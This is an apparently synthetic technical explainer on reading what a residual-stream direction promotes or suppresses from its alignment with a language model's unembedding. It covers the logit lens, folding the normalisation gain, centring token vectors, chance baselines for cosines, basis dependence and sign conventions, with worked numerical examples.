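# Reading What a Residual-Stream Direction Promotes or Suppresses from Its Alignment with the Unembedding

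## Residual-stream directions, logits and the logit lens

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each position it computes a vector, a long list of numbers, and uses it to score every token that could come next. Interpretability researchers, who study what the numbers inside such models represent, often construct other vectors of the same length, each meant to represent one behaviour or concept, such as refusing a request or writing in French. These vectors are called directions. One way to find out what a direction does, which takes little compute, is to compare it with the vectors the model uses to score tokens. If it points roughly the same way as the vector for "coffee", then adding it to the model's internal state should make "coffee" more likely, and if it points the opposite way, adding it should make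 "coffee" less likely.

Comparing a direction with the unembedding takes one matrix multiplication and no prompts. It fails in several known ways, most of which come from the arithmetic that converts the internal state into output probabilities.

### From a token to a probability

Nearly all current language models are transformers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes their computation in the form that most interpretability work uses. At each token position, the model looks up the token's embedding, a vector of d numbers (768 in the smallest GPT-2, 1,600 in the largest). The vector then passes through a stack of layers, each with an attention block, which brings in information from earlier positions, and a feed-forward block, which works on each position separately. Each block adds its output to the vector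 rather than replacing it.

The running vector is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. At any depth, it is the original embedding plus everything the earlier blocks have added.

After the last block comes the final normalisation. It divides the state by a measure of its size and multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. Llama 2 and many other recent models use RMSNorm, where the measure of size is the root mean square of the coordinates. The older LayerNorm also subtracts the mean beforehand and adds a learned offset at the end. The model then takes the dot product of the result with one output vector per token, the token's unembedding vector. That dot product is the token's logit:

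$$\text{logit}_t = u_t \cdot \left(g \odot \frac{h}{\rho}\right) + b_t$$

Here $h$ is the final state, $\rho$ its scale, $g$ the gain, $u_t$ the unembedding vector of token $t$, and $b_t$ a bias that many models lack. The symbol $\odot$ means coordinate-by-coordinate multiplication. With LayerNorm, $h$ is the state after mean subtraction. The learned offset only adds a constant to each token's logit, so it can be included in $b_t$.

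The softmax turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum:

$$p_t = \frac{e^{\text{logit}_t}}{\sum_s e^{\text{logit}_s}}$$

Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a logit is meaningful only relative to other logits. The difference between two tokens' logits is the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. In an example from *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2023), the smallest GPT-2 assigns a probability of 2.2% to "has" and 0.1% to "have" after "A report about the Impressionists". The ratio is 22, so the logits differ by ln 22, or about 3.1.

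### What an added vector contributes

Suppose that someone adds a vector $v$ to the final state. If $\rho$ stays where it was, the logit of token $t$ changes by

$$\Delta_t = \frac{u_t \cdot (g \odot v)}{\rho}$$

The expression depends on the state $h$ only through $\rho$, which is the same for every token. The order in which $v$ raises and lowers the tokens therefore depends only on $v$ and the model's weights, so we can read it without any prompts.

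But $\rho$ does not stay where it was, because adding a vector usually changes the length of the state. Write $\rho'$ for the new scale. The exact change is

$$\Delta_t = \frac{u_t \cdot (g \odot v)}{\rho'} + \left(\frac{\rho}{\rho'} - 1\right)(\text{logit}_t - b_t)$$

The extra term moves all the existing logits towards zero if $v$ lengthens the state and away from zero if $v$ shortens it. This term is nearly zero when $v$ is small and at right angles to $h$, but it can be as large as the term being measured when $v$ lies partly along $h$.

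The usual remedy is to treat the normalisation scale as a constant. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind study of a 7-billion-parameter model, fixes the scale at the value it took when the model ran, which makes every block's contribution to the logits exactly linear. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) compares fixed-scale estimates for attention heads with the measured effect of removing each head's direct contribution. The estimates were off by about 49% of the measured effect on average, with a confidence interval from 30% to 66%. The error fell to zero in a version of the model fine-tuned to work without LayerNorm, so the normalisation accounts for the whole gap.

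*How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023), which analyses how GPT-2 compares numbers, repeats the fixed reading with a method that recomputes the normalisation. The summed contributions of the neurons it examined differed only in magnitude. This is compatible with the earlier result, because an error of half the effect is a serious problem for predicting how far a logit will move but may matter little for identifying which tokens move most. Both results concern components of GPT-2 models, and neither tests a direction that someone has trained and added from outside.

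### Where directions come from

Researchers make directions in several ways, and the alignment calculation is the same for all of them. To train a steering vector, they freeze the model's weights and use gradient descent to adjust one vector until adding it to the residual stream produces the desired behaviour. They can also find a direction without optimisation by taking a difference of means, which is the average state on prompts that show the behaviour minus the average state on prompts that do not.

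A probe is a linear classifier trained to detect some property from the state, and its weight vector is also a direction. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026), a survey of the field, repeats the standard caution that an accurate probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. A probe's weights can therefore have a readable token list that has little to do with what the model does.

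Other directions come from decomposing the model into parts. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a large dictionary of directions such that each state is approximately a sum of a few of them with non-negative weights. Each dictionary entry is a feature, and its decoder vector is the direction to read. One of the survey's examples is a feature whose highest-scoring tokens include "Food" and "food". The output weights of a neuron in a feed-forward block form a vector, which the block adds to the residual stream in proportion to the neuron's activation. Singular vectors come from decomposing a weight matrix into perpendicular directions, ordered by how strongly the matrix acts along each. A 2023 update to the paper by Elhage and colleagues cites work by Millidge and colleagues on whether singular vectors are interpretable.

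### How the method developed

This approach began with the logit lens, which the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced and named in a 2020 blog post, *interpreting GPT*. *interpreting GPT* applied the output step of the largest GPT-2, which has 48 layers, to the model's intermediate states as though each were the last. The results mostly made sense. Very early layers sometimes gave nonsense, later ones gave guesses with the right part of speech or register, and the guesses then improved. The distribution was often close to the final one well before the last layer. When the model was predicting the rest of "an aut", the top guess partway through was "oreceptor", which later layers changed to the correct "oregressive".

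As the post points out, the logit lens could have failed, since a model could rotate its state at every layer, compute exactly the same outputs, and yield gibberish under the lens. The post's explanation for why it works is that each block only adds to the state, and ordinary training favours many small changes over a few big ones, so the coordinates tend to keep their meaning from layer to layer. The post also warns that the states probably hold information that no list of tokens will reveal. In one test, GPT-2 correctly repeated the word "plasma" from earlier in its prompt, yet "plasma" ranked low under the lens until the last few layers, so the model must have carried the word in some other form. The lens turned out to work less well on other model families than on GPT-2, and *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) proposes a trained correction for them.

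*MicroLens* (2026) defines the logit lens as the final normalisation followed by the unembedding, while Zhang and colleagues write it with the unembedding alone. The two versions can give considerably different logits for a state, since the normalisation's gain stretches some coordinates more than others.

Elhage and colleagues shifted the focus from residual-stream states to the components that make them up. They start with a transformer with no layers, which can only map a token's embedding straight to the unembedding, so the best it can do is learn which token tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". A deeper model keeps this direct path and also has one from every block's output to the logits. Since the state is a sum, they argued, one can multiply out the weights and look at each part separately. Scoring a single component's output in this way is now called direct logit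 attribution, which *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) presents as an extension of the logit lens.

In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) multiplied the output weights of individual neurons by the token vectors and sorted the vocabulary by the result. One neuron in GPT-2 had "drinks", "coffee", "tea", "soda" and "sushi" near the top. To check that people were not just seeing patterns in noise, they had graduate students look for a shared concept among the top 30 tokens, both for real neurons and for random vectors with matching statistics. In GPT-2, the students tied 37% of the real neurons' top tokens to a concept, against 16% for the random vectors. In a second model, trained on Wikipedia text, they tied 55% against 23%. The patterns in real neurons are therefore not just noise, although people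 also find themes in random word lists.

Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, extended the treatment to attention weights and the rest of the parameters. In an experiment close to the case of a learned direction, they fine-tuned GPT-2 to classify film reviews, subtracted the old weights from the new, and read the difference in vocabulary terms. They found words that people use to praise or pan films. Their framework needs a linear output step, which GPT models have but BERT lacks. They leave out normalisation because they argue that it changes only the magnitude of an update. This is true of the division by $\rho$, but the gain rescales each coordinate of a vector by a different amount and so can change its direction.

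### Decoding a state and decoding a direction

The logit lens decodes a residual-stream state into a prediction, which *What do your logits know?* (2026) describes as what the model would predict if nothing more were added to the stream. A direction, by contrast, is an amount to be added to a state. Multiplying it by the unembedding gives a change in logits, and the effect of that change on the probabilities depends on the state the direction is added to.

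A made-up model shows the difference. Its state has two coordinates, and its vocabulary has three tokens, "cat", "dog" and "the", with unembedding vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0). The gain cancels the scale, and there are no biases. A state of (2, 1) gives logits of 2, 1 and −2, which the softmax converts to probabilities of about 72% for "cat", 27% for "dog" and 1% for "the". The direction (−1, 1) has dot products of −1, +1 and +1 with the three unembedding vectors. Adding it moves the state to (1, 2), which has the same length as before, so the fixed-scale formula holds exactly. The new probabilities are about 26% for "cat", 71% for "dog" and 3.5% for "the".

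Decoding the direction as if it were a state means applying the softmax to −1, +1 and +1, which gives 47% each for "dog" and "the". Those percentages don't correspond to anything in the model. The direction favours the two tokens equally because it multiplies the odds of each against "cat" by the same factor, but "the" started with almost zero probability, so its probability stays small. It is therefore better not to convert a direction's dot products into probabilities.

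### The basic reading and what it takes for granted

Most people start from a rule that Geva and colleagues state almost in passing: a positive dot product with a token's vector raises that token's probability, and a negative one lowers it. They also split a neuron's effect into a fixed score for each token, set by the weights, and a coefficient that varies with the input. The same split applies to any direction. The rule assumes a positive coefficient, so subtracting the direction reverses the sign of its effect on every token.

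Strictly, the rule holds for logits. If a direction changes the logit of token $t$ by $\Delta_t$, the token's probability changes by the factor

$$\frac{p'_t}{p_t} = \frac{e^{\Delta_t}}{\sum_s p_s e^{\Delta_s}}$$

The probability of token $t$ rises only if $e^{\Delta_t}$ exceeds the average of $e^{\Delta_i}$ over all tokens $i$, weighted by their current probabilities. A token with a small positive score can therefore become less likely when the model's most likely tokens have larger scores.

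The rule also relies on the direction being related to the unembedding. Elhage and colleagues found that in models with wide residual streams, embeddings and unembeddings mostly occupy a fairly small share of the dimensions, which leaves the rest free for blocks to pass information to one another. A direction that lies mainly in those remaining dimensions will still produce a sorted token list, because any vector does, but its main effect may be to change what later blocks compute.

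That last possibility is the biggest assumption. The alignment describes a direction's direct effect, which is the change in logits when the vector reaches the unembedding untouched. The total effect of adding the vector also includes every response of the later layers. The two are the same for a vector added after the last block, but they can differ for one added earlier. McGrath and colleagues measured this difference for the model's own layers, though not for added directions. On prompts that ask for a fact, they compared each layer's direct contribution to the top token's logit with the change in that logit when they replaced the layer's output with its output on another prompt. The two measures correlated poorly except in the late layers. For most prompts and layers, the direct contribution was also larger than the change, although one would expect the change to be at least as large.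 Later layers were changing their own outputs in ways that made up for the loss.

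## Computing the alignment

With a fixed normalisation scale, a direction $v$ changes the logit of token $t$ by $u_t \cdot (g \odot v)/\rho$. Multiplying $v$ by a matrix with one row per token gives this change for every token at once. The output weights that come with a model need adjusting first, because they leave out the gain and include a component that cannot affect any prediction. Xu (2026), in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, gives a full recipe and tries it on ten models from the Pythia, Llama and Qwen families. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, uses the same adjusted vectors to divide a logit among individual neurons and attention channels.

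### Folding in the gain

Since $u_t \cdot (g \odot v) = (g \odot u_t) \cdot v$, one can multiply the gain into the token vectors once and then work with the folded vectors $w_t = g \odot u_t$.

Leaving out the final normalization layer's gain can change which token ranks highest. For example, if token A has the vector (1, 0), token B has (0, 3), and the direction is (1, 1), the raw dot products are 1 for A and 3 for B. If the gain is 2 on the first coordinate and 0.1 on the second, folding it into the token vectors changes the dot products to 2 for A and 0.3 for B, so A ranks above B.

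Gains in real models can be this uneven. Xu found a few coordinates in Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B where the gain is close to zero. A direction's components in those coordinates barely affect the logits, but a calculation with the raw weights counts them in full. In one set of changes that Xu made to the final state of Qwen3-8B, two such coordinates accounted for 43% of the squared length on average.

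Models differ in how they store the gain, so it helps to check the model's code. Gemma 2, for example, stores the gain minus one, so a stored value of −0.3 means a gain of 0.7. Using the stored number as the gain gives the wrong size and, in this example, the wrong sign. Some interpretability libraries also fold in the gain when they load a model, and folding it in again squares it.

LayerNorm needs one more step because it subtracts the mean before applying the gain, as the formula in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) shows. This removes the part of $v$ that is equal in all coordinates, so a direction (4, 2, 0, 2) acts as (2, 0, −2, 0). One should therefore subtract the mean from $v$ before multiplying by the gain. For a cosine, one must also subtract each folded token vector's own mean, since its length would otherwise include a component that no mean-subtracted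 state can have. Xu does both subtractions at once by working in one dimension fewer, so the matrix for Pythia-1B, whose states have 2,048 coordinates, has 2,047 columns.

Ranking tokens by alignment does not require $\rho$. To predict how far a logit will move, one divides the alignment by $\rho$, measured on the kind of prompt in question, and multiplies by the coefficient used to add the direction.

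### Subtracting the average token vector

Since the softmax ignores a constant added to every logit, any component that all the token vectors share has no effect on the model's output. Subtracting the average vector $\bar w$ removes it:

$$s_t = (w_t - \bar w) \cdot v$$

This centred score differs from the plain dot product by $\bar w \cdot v$, which is the same for every token, so centring keeps the tokens in the same order. But it changes the cosines, sometimes drastically. In the three-token model of the previous section, "cat", "dog" and "the" had the vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0). Adding (0, 10) to all three doesn't change the model's predictions. The direction (−1, 1) makes "cat" less likely relative to the other two tokens, but its cosines with the new vectors are 0.63 for "cat", 0.71 for "dog" and 0.77 for "the", so it seems to promote all three. After centring, the cosines are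 −0.89, 0.71 and 0.45 for both the original and the shifted vectors.

Real output matrices appear to have a shared component of this kind. Miyashita (2026), in *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, decomposed the raw output matrices of three open models into singular directions, without folding or centring. The first singular value was 1.9 times the second in GPT-OSS-120B, 3.8 times in Gemma-2-2B and 5.9 times in Qwen2.5-1.5B. A squared singular value is the sum of all tokens' squared components along that direction, so in Qwen2.5-1.5B this sum is about 35 times as large for the first direction as for the second. A large average vector would produce such a gap. Miyashita takes the gaps as evidence of how each company chose its training data, but because the matrices were not centred, the gaps could also come from a shared offset.

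This average weights every token equally, but whether a token becomes more likely depends on the probability-weighted average. The main advantage of equal weighting is that it needs no prompts, but it includes tens of thousands of tokens that have almost no chance of appearing. A centred score of zero therefore means that the token's logit changes by the average amount across the vocabulary, and its probability may still go up or down.

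For two particular tokens, say "yes" and "no", the difference of their scores, $(w_{\text{yes}} - w_{\text{no}}) \cdot v$, avoids this issue because it contains no average. Dividing the difference by $\rho$ gives the change in the log odds of "yes" against "no".

Xu repeated the main experiment, which concerns the directions that the unembedding amplifies least, in the basis of the raw weights, without this preparation. Nine of the ten models gave the same result. In Pythia-70M, the smallest, the result reversed. Changes that had altered the prediction several times as much as random ones altered it only 0.71 times as much in the raw basis.

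### Dot product or cosine

The cosine is the dot product divided by the lengths of both vectors. Dividing by the length of $v$ affects all tokens alike. Dividing by the length of the token vector does not, and the two measures can therefore rank the vocabulary in quite different orders. For the direction (1, 0) and three made-up tokens, with vectors already folded and centred, the orders are exactly opposite:

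| Token | Vector | Length | Dot product | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the" | (0.9, 2.0) | 2.19 | 0.9 | 0.41 |
| "coffee" | (0.6, 0.8) | 1.00 | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| "espresso" | (0.3, 0.1) | 0.32 | 0.3 | 0.95 |

Adding twice this direction to a state with $\rho = 1$ raises the logit of "the" by 1.8, "coffee" by 1.2 and "espresso" by 0.6, if the scale does not change. The token "the" gains the most, although its vector is the least similar to the direction.

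The dot product is the right choice for predicting what the model will do, because the model computes dot products. The cosine is useful for measuring how much of a direction lies along a token's vector. Its square is the share of the direction's squared length that lies along that vector. If a direction has a cosine of 0.1 with "coffee", 99% of its squared length is orthogonal to the "coffee" vector, even if "coffee" is at the top of the list.

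Miyashita defends the cosine for output vectors on the grounds that a logit equals the length of the state times the length of the token vector times the cosine between them. But token vectors differ in length, so this formula counts against using the cosine to predict logits. It seems sensible to print both the cosine and the dot product, and to look at any token that ranks high on only one of them.

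### Unused tokens and near-duplicates

Some rows of the unembedding matrix belong to tokens the model never learned to use, such as entries that pad the vocabulary to a convenient size, entries reserved for later, and strings that hardly occur in the training text. Depending on the model, the vectors of these tokens can be far longer or far shorter than the rest. Long vectors crowd both ends of a list ranked by dot product for almost any direction. Very short ones make the cosine unreliable, because dividing by a tiny length magnifies whatever noise is left.

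Xu keeps the padding rows in the matrix but considers only real tokens as candidates for the next word. The padding rows received an average probability below 3 in 10 million and never ranked first, which is a good reason to keep them when weighting effects by probability, as Xu mostly does. A sorted token list has no such weighting, so it is better to drop the rows that correspond to no string in the tokenizer before computing the average. The next step is to plot the lengths of the remaining vectors and inspect both tails.

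I would be slower to drop strange tokens that the model can in fact produce. 

A token with an odd vector can still be informative, so marking such tokens in the list is safer than deleting them. Some are glitch tokens, which are in the vocabulary but make a model behave erratically. Miyashita computed a score from the output matrix of GPT-OSS-120B alone, and it picked out a Chinese token that users had already reported as a glitch.

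Tokens with nearly the same vector cause a subtler problem. For each singular direction, Miyashita took the 20 highest-scoring tokens and averaged the cosines between their vectors. In Gemma-2-2B the highest average was 0.88, for a group of spellings from old printed books that use a long "ſ" for "s", as in "Houſe". In Qwen2.5-1.5B the tightest groups were Korean characters, with averages up to 0.66. These vectors are uncentred, so the shared component accounts for some of the closeness. Even so, a direction that happens to lie near one of these tokens lies near all of them, so a list of twenty old spellings is closer to one piece of evidence than to twenty.

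### What chance produces

Sorting tokens by cosine produces a top token even when the direction is pure noise, so the cosines need a baseline. If a direction is drawn uniformly at random in $d$ dimensions, its cosine with a given token vector has mean zero and standard deviation $1/\sqrt d$, and its distribution is very nearly normal for large $d$. The standard deviation is $1/\sqrt d$ because the squared coordinates of a unit vector sum to one, so each averages $1/d$, and the token vector can be chosen as one of the coordinate axes.

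The top entry is the largest of $V$ such cosines, one per token. If they were independent, it would be about

$$c_{\max} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt d}\left[\sqrt{2 \ln V} - \frac{\ln \ln V + \ln 4\pi}{2\sqrt{2 \ln V}}\right]$$

Llama-3.1-8B has $d = 4096$ and $V = 128{,}256$, so the standard deviation of the cosine is 1/64, or about 0.016. The bracket comes to 4.85 − 0.52, or about 4.34, so the largest cosine expected by chance is about 0.068. For the smallest GPT-2, with 768 dimensions and 50,257 tokens, the same formula gives about 0.149. A top cosine of 0.10 is therefore unremarkable in GPT-2. In the Llama model it is 6.4 standard deviations from zero, and chance would produce one that large somewhere in the vocabulary for about one in 100,000 directions.

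How strong a cosine is as evidence also depends on whether one chose the token in advance. In the Llama model, a cosine of 0.05 with a token chosen beforehand is 3.2 standard deviations above zero, which a random direction reaches about once in 1,500 tries. Across the whole vocabulary, a random direction should have a cosine above 0.05 with about 88 tokens.

Real token vectors are not independent, as the old spellings in Gemma show. Duplicates reduce the effective number of draws, so a random direction's maximum alignment will tend to be somewhat below the formula's value. But the maximum depends only weakly on the number of draws. If the 128,256 Llama tokens amounted to 10,000 independent ones, the expected maximum would fall from 0.068 to 0.058.

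A worse problem is that the directions people study are not equally likely to point anywhere. Learned directions come from a model's states, and both these states and the token vectors vary much more along some directions than others. *How Does Attention Help?* (2026) decomposed the centred token matrix of GPT-2 and found about 10 to 30 directions along which the token vectors vary distinctly more than along the rest. *Your UnEmbedding Matrix is Secretly a Feature Lens for Text Embeddings* (2026) removed singular directions of the unembedding one at a time in Qwen2.5, Mistral and Llama-3.1 models. Removing those with the largest or smallest singular values affected the logits of frequent tokens most. Xu found that the states shortly before the output also have disproportionately high variance along both sets of directions.

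These findings suggest that a difference between two average states will often have a component at the ends of the spectrum, whatever the prompts were about, and that this component will move common words up or down together. The formula for random directions does not account for this component, so it can make an ordinary alignment look remarkable.

The remedy is to build control directions the same way as the real one, but without its content. For a difference of means, one can shuffle the labels on the prompts and recompute the difference a thousand times, which takes little compute once the states are saved. For a trained steering vector, one can train others on unrelated behaviours, and for an SAE feature, one can use the other features in the dictionary. An easier substitute is to draw random vectors with the same covariance as the states, much as Geva and colleagues matched the statistics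 of their random vectors to those of real neurons. Each control goes through the same folding and centring as the real direction, and its highest score goes into the baseline.

The result can depend on which properties the controls share with the real case. Xu measured how much of the difference between the vectors of the model's two most likely next tokens lies in the 5% of directions that the unembedding amplifies least. The share was far larger than for pairs drawn evenly from the vocabulary, but most of that gap came from word frequency. Pairs matched to the real ones for word frequency had 7 to 11 times the share of the evenly drawn pairs, and the real pairs had only 1.3 to 1.6 times the share of the matched ones.

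### Does the cosine depend on the choice of basis?

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, raise a more basic objection. Multiplying every token vector by any invertible matrix $A$, and every final state by its transposed inverse $A^{-\top}$, leaves all the dot products unchanged, and therefore all the probabilities. Training depends only on the probabilities, so nothing in it favours one version over the other. The angles, however, can take almost any value. For example, a direction (1, 0) and a token vector (1, 1) have a dot product of 1 and a cosine of 0.71. Dividing the token's second coordinate by ten and multiplying the direction's by ten keeps the dot product at 1 but raises the cosine to 0.995. Doing the same to the first coordinates instead also keeps the dot product at 1 but lowers the cosine to 0.0995.

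*Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) shows that cosines can depend on an arbitrary rescaling in simple linear models, such as film recommenders that learn one vector per user and one per item. Under one common training penalty, the coordinates of the item vectors can be rescaled freely if those of the user vectors are rescaled inversely. This keeps the solution optimal and the user-item dot products unchanged, but it can change the cosines between items. One such rescaling makes all the item vectors perpendicular, so the cosine between any two different items is zero. Under another penalty, which acts on the user and item vectors separately as weight decay does, the solution can only be rotated, and rotation preserves cosines. Steck and colleagues expect deep networks to have the same problem or a worse one, but their proofs and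 simulations cover only linear models.

Normalisation layers leave a transformer less freedom than the objection assumes. A rotation preserves a state's length and therefore the scale that RMSNorm divides by, so one can rotate the whole residual stream and undo the rotation in the weights that read from it. *SliceGPT* (2024) uses this fact to compress models. A general matrix $A$ stretches some states more than others, so dividing by length gives different results. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), which analyses what outsiders can recover of a model's weights, likewise has to replace general invertible matrices with rotations and reflections when it accounts for normalisation. LayerNorm reduces the freedom further because, as *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) points out, removing the mean singles out the direction whose coordinates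 are all equal.

The cosine is well defined only once the gain is folded into the unembedding. Doubling the gain on a coordinate and halving that coordinate in every unembedding vector leaves the model's output unchanged, at least if the model does not reuse the unembedding as its input embedding. This rescaling changes the cosine between $v$ and the raw vector $u_t$, but not the cosine between $v$ and the folded vector $w_t$. Steck and colleagues describe the same freedom to rescale coordinates. *QuaRot* (2024), another compression method, also absorbs the gain into the neighbouring weights, because its rotations work only if the normalisation does not rescale individual coordinates.

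*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) argues that a claim about a model must hold under every change of basis that leaves the model's function intact. A cosine is therefore meaningful if the permitted changes are rotations and uniform rescalings. A folded cosine in the residual stream meets this condition, but a cosine between the queries or keys inside an attention head does not, because those spaces allow far more general changes. The paper adds that an angle measured in one trained set of weights supports a broader claim only if it stays stable when the model is retrained.

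A well-defined angle may still be a poor measure of similarity in meaning. Park and colleagues therefore choose an inner product under which the directions for two concepts are perpendicular if either concept can change without the other, as language and gender can in "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine". They assume that, for a word drawn uniformly at random from the vocabulary, knowing that it is French barely helps predict whether it refers to a man or a woman. From this they derive a family of inner products and use the simplest, $a^\top \Sigma^{-1} b$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the token vectors. They call it a causal inner product and acknowledge that they have no principle for preferring it to the others.

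*The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same construction in the form of a change of basis for both states and tokens. For a direction and a token, with $\tilde w_t = w_t - \bar w$, the resulting cosine is

$$\cos_C(v, t) = \frac{s_t}{\sqrt{v^\top \Sigma\, v}\;\sqrt{\tilde w_t^\top \Sigma^{-1} \tilde w_t}}$$

The numerator is the centred score from before. The first factor in the denominator is the standard deviation of the direction's scores over the vocabulary, so dividing by it gives a z-score, the number of standard deviations between a token's score and the mean. The second factor is the token's length in the new geometry, and the square of this length averages exactly $d$ over the vocabulary. All three quantities stay the same under any invertible change of basis.

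The evidence that this geometry matches meaning is weaker than it first looked. In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) found the perpendicular concepts reported by Park and colleagues almost everywhere, including where they should not occur. Random vectors in high dimensions are nearly perpendicular anyway, and multiplying by $\Sigma^{-1}$ makes the pattern more likely. The causal inner product also weights all tokens equally. Xu shows that a direction's length under it measures how far the direction moves the logits across all tokens, so a direction that mostly changes the logits of implausible tokens still counts as long. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (2026) starts from the geometry of the output distribution instead, though its experiments cover only the softmax layer.

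Much of this dispute does not affect how tokens are ranked. The z-score is the centred score divided by a single number for the whole vocabulary, so both give the same order, and that order is the same in every basis. Only rankings by cosine depend on the choice of inner product.

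## Reading the sign

Sorting the vocabulary by score shows which tokens gain most from a direction relative to the others, but not which tokens become more likely and which become less likely. The boundary between the two groups depends on the prompt and isn't always at zero, so a token with a clearly positive alignment can become less likely. The order of the list can also be reversed, because some methods for constructing a direction don't determine whether the result is $v$ or $-v$.

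### When a token's probability rises

Suppose that the normalisation scale stays fixed, in units where it equals 1, and let $w_t$ be the token vector with the gain folded in. Adding $\alpha v$ to the final state then changes the logit of token $t$ by $\alpha\, v \cdot w_t$. In logarithms, the earlier formula for the change in a token's probability becomes

$$\log p_t(\alpha) - \log p_t(0) = \alpha\, v \cdot w_t - \log \sum_s p_s(0)\, e^{\alpha\, v \cdot w_s}$$

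The first term depends on the token. The second is the same for every token and keeps the probabilities summing to one. Differentiating at $\alpha = 0$ gives the effect of a very small step:

$$\left.\frac{d \log p_t}{d\alpha}\right|_{\alpha=0} = v \cdot w_t - \sum_s p_s(0)\, v \cdot w_s$$

A small step along $v$ raises a token's probability only if the token's score is above the average score weighted by the model's current probabilities. A token with a negative score can therefore gain probability if that average is even lower. Centring the scores doesn't change this comparison.

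For example, take the direction $v = (1, 0)$ and three made-up tokens that start out equally likely:

| Token | Vector | Cosine with $v$ | Score | Start | After adding $v$ | After adding $-v$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | 0.89 | 2 | 0.333 | 0.245 | 0.245 |
| B | (3, −1) | 0.95 | 3 | 0.333 | 0.665 | 0.090 |
| C | (1, 1) | 0.71 | 1 | 0.333 | 0.090 | 0.665 |

Adding $v$ makes two of the three tokens less likely, even though all three cosines are positive and fairly large. The average score at the start is 2. Token B's probability rises because its score is above that average, while token C's falls because its score is below. Token A is exactly at the average, so a tiny step leaves its probability unchanged. A full step lowers it by about a quarter, because probability moves to B along the way and raises the average score above 2.

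For every direction, the average score grows with $\alpha$ at a rate equal to the variance of the scores, which is never negative. A token's probability can therefore rise only until the average reaches that token's score, and then it falls. The average never reaches the highest score in the vocabulary, so the probabilities of tokens with that score never start to fall. A token that fails the small-step test also can't gain probability from a larger step in the same direction.

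The starting probabilities matter as much as the scores. If the scores stay the same but A, B and C start at 0.10, 0.01 and 0.89, the average score is only 1.12, and adding $v$ raises the probability of A to 0.22 instead of lowering it as before. With larger coefficients, A's probability peaks at about 0.35 near $\alpha = 2.2$, then falls to 0.06 by $\alpha = 5$, where B's is 0.93.

When a model is nearly certain of its next token, the average is close to that token's score. Whether another token becomes more likely then depends on whether it has a higher score. It therefore helps to note the scores of the tokens the model usually predicts on the prompts of interest, and to compare the other scores with those.

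Comparisons between two tokens are simpler, because the shared term cancels:

$$\frac{p_t(\alpha)}{p_s(\alpha)} = \frac{p_t(0)}{p_s(0)}\; e^{\alpha\, v \cdot (w_t - w_s)}$$

The odds change exponentially with the coefficient. In the example, the odds of B against C grow by a factor of 7.4 at $\alpha = 1$, 55 at $\alpha = 2$ and 403 at $\alpha = 3$. As long as the scale stays fixed, the sign of a comparison between two tokens is the same on every prompt, so "this direction favours B over C" is a safer claim than "this direction promotes B".

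Multiplying a token's odds by the same factor can change its probability by very different amounts. A factor of 7.4 takes a token from 30% to 76%, but from 1% to only 7%. Sadeghi and Becker (2026) found a similar pattern in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* when they steered three models towards "unknown" on factual questions and counted how often the models declined to answer. Abstentions rose by 18 to 44 percentage points where a model's wrong answer recurred in at most two of five samples, but by only 2 to 5 points where it recurred in at least four. The softmax can be only part of the explanation, because they added the vector a little before the middle of the network and later layers could still respond to it.

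### Orientation, coefficient and alignment

Whether a direction raises or lowers a token's logit depends on three signs: the orientation of the stored vector, the sign of the coefficient that multiplies it when the model runs, and the sign of its alignment with the token. Suppose a neuron's output vector has a score of −1 with "coffee". From its token list, the neuron appears to suppress "coffee", but on a prompt where its activation is −2, it raises the logit by 2.

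The sign of a direction $v$ is a convention, since replacing $v$ with $-v$ and reversing every coefficient changes nothing in the model. The claim that $v$ promotes a token is therefore incomplete without the sign of its coefficient. How a researcher or a model produces the direction determines how much one can know about the coefficient's sign in advance.

Training determines the sign of a trained steering vector, so adding the vector with a positive coefficient pushes the model towards whatever reduces the training loss. The vector's name may be a less reliable guide. If a researcher trains a vector to make refusals rarer and saves it as "refusal", anyone who goes by the name will interpret the token list the wrong way round.

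The order of subtraction determines which way a difference-of-means direction points. Sadeghi and Becker subtract the average state for texts labelled 0 from the average for texts labelled 1. The label 1 marks true answers in one dataset and positive reviews in another, so their directions point towards truth and towards praise. Subtracting in the other order would reverse both vectors.

Some published directions look like a difference of means but weight the two averages unequally. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, copied states from a model's written reasoning into a run where the model had to answer at once. They called a state "recovering" if the answer was then correct and "failed" otherwise. Their direction is the recovering average minus half the failed average, which equals the plain difference plus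 half the failed average. They report that the two averages are close together, so the added half of the failed average is probably larger than the difference. A token list made from this direction would mostly show what both kinds of state have in common, and reversing the direction would not give one from success to failure.

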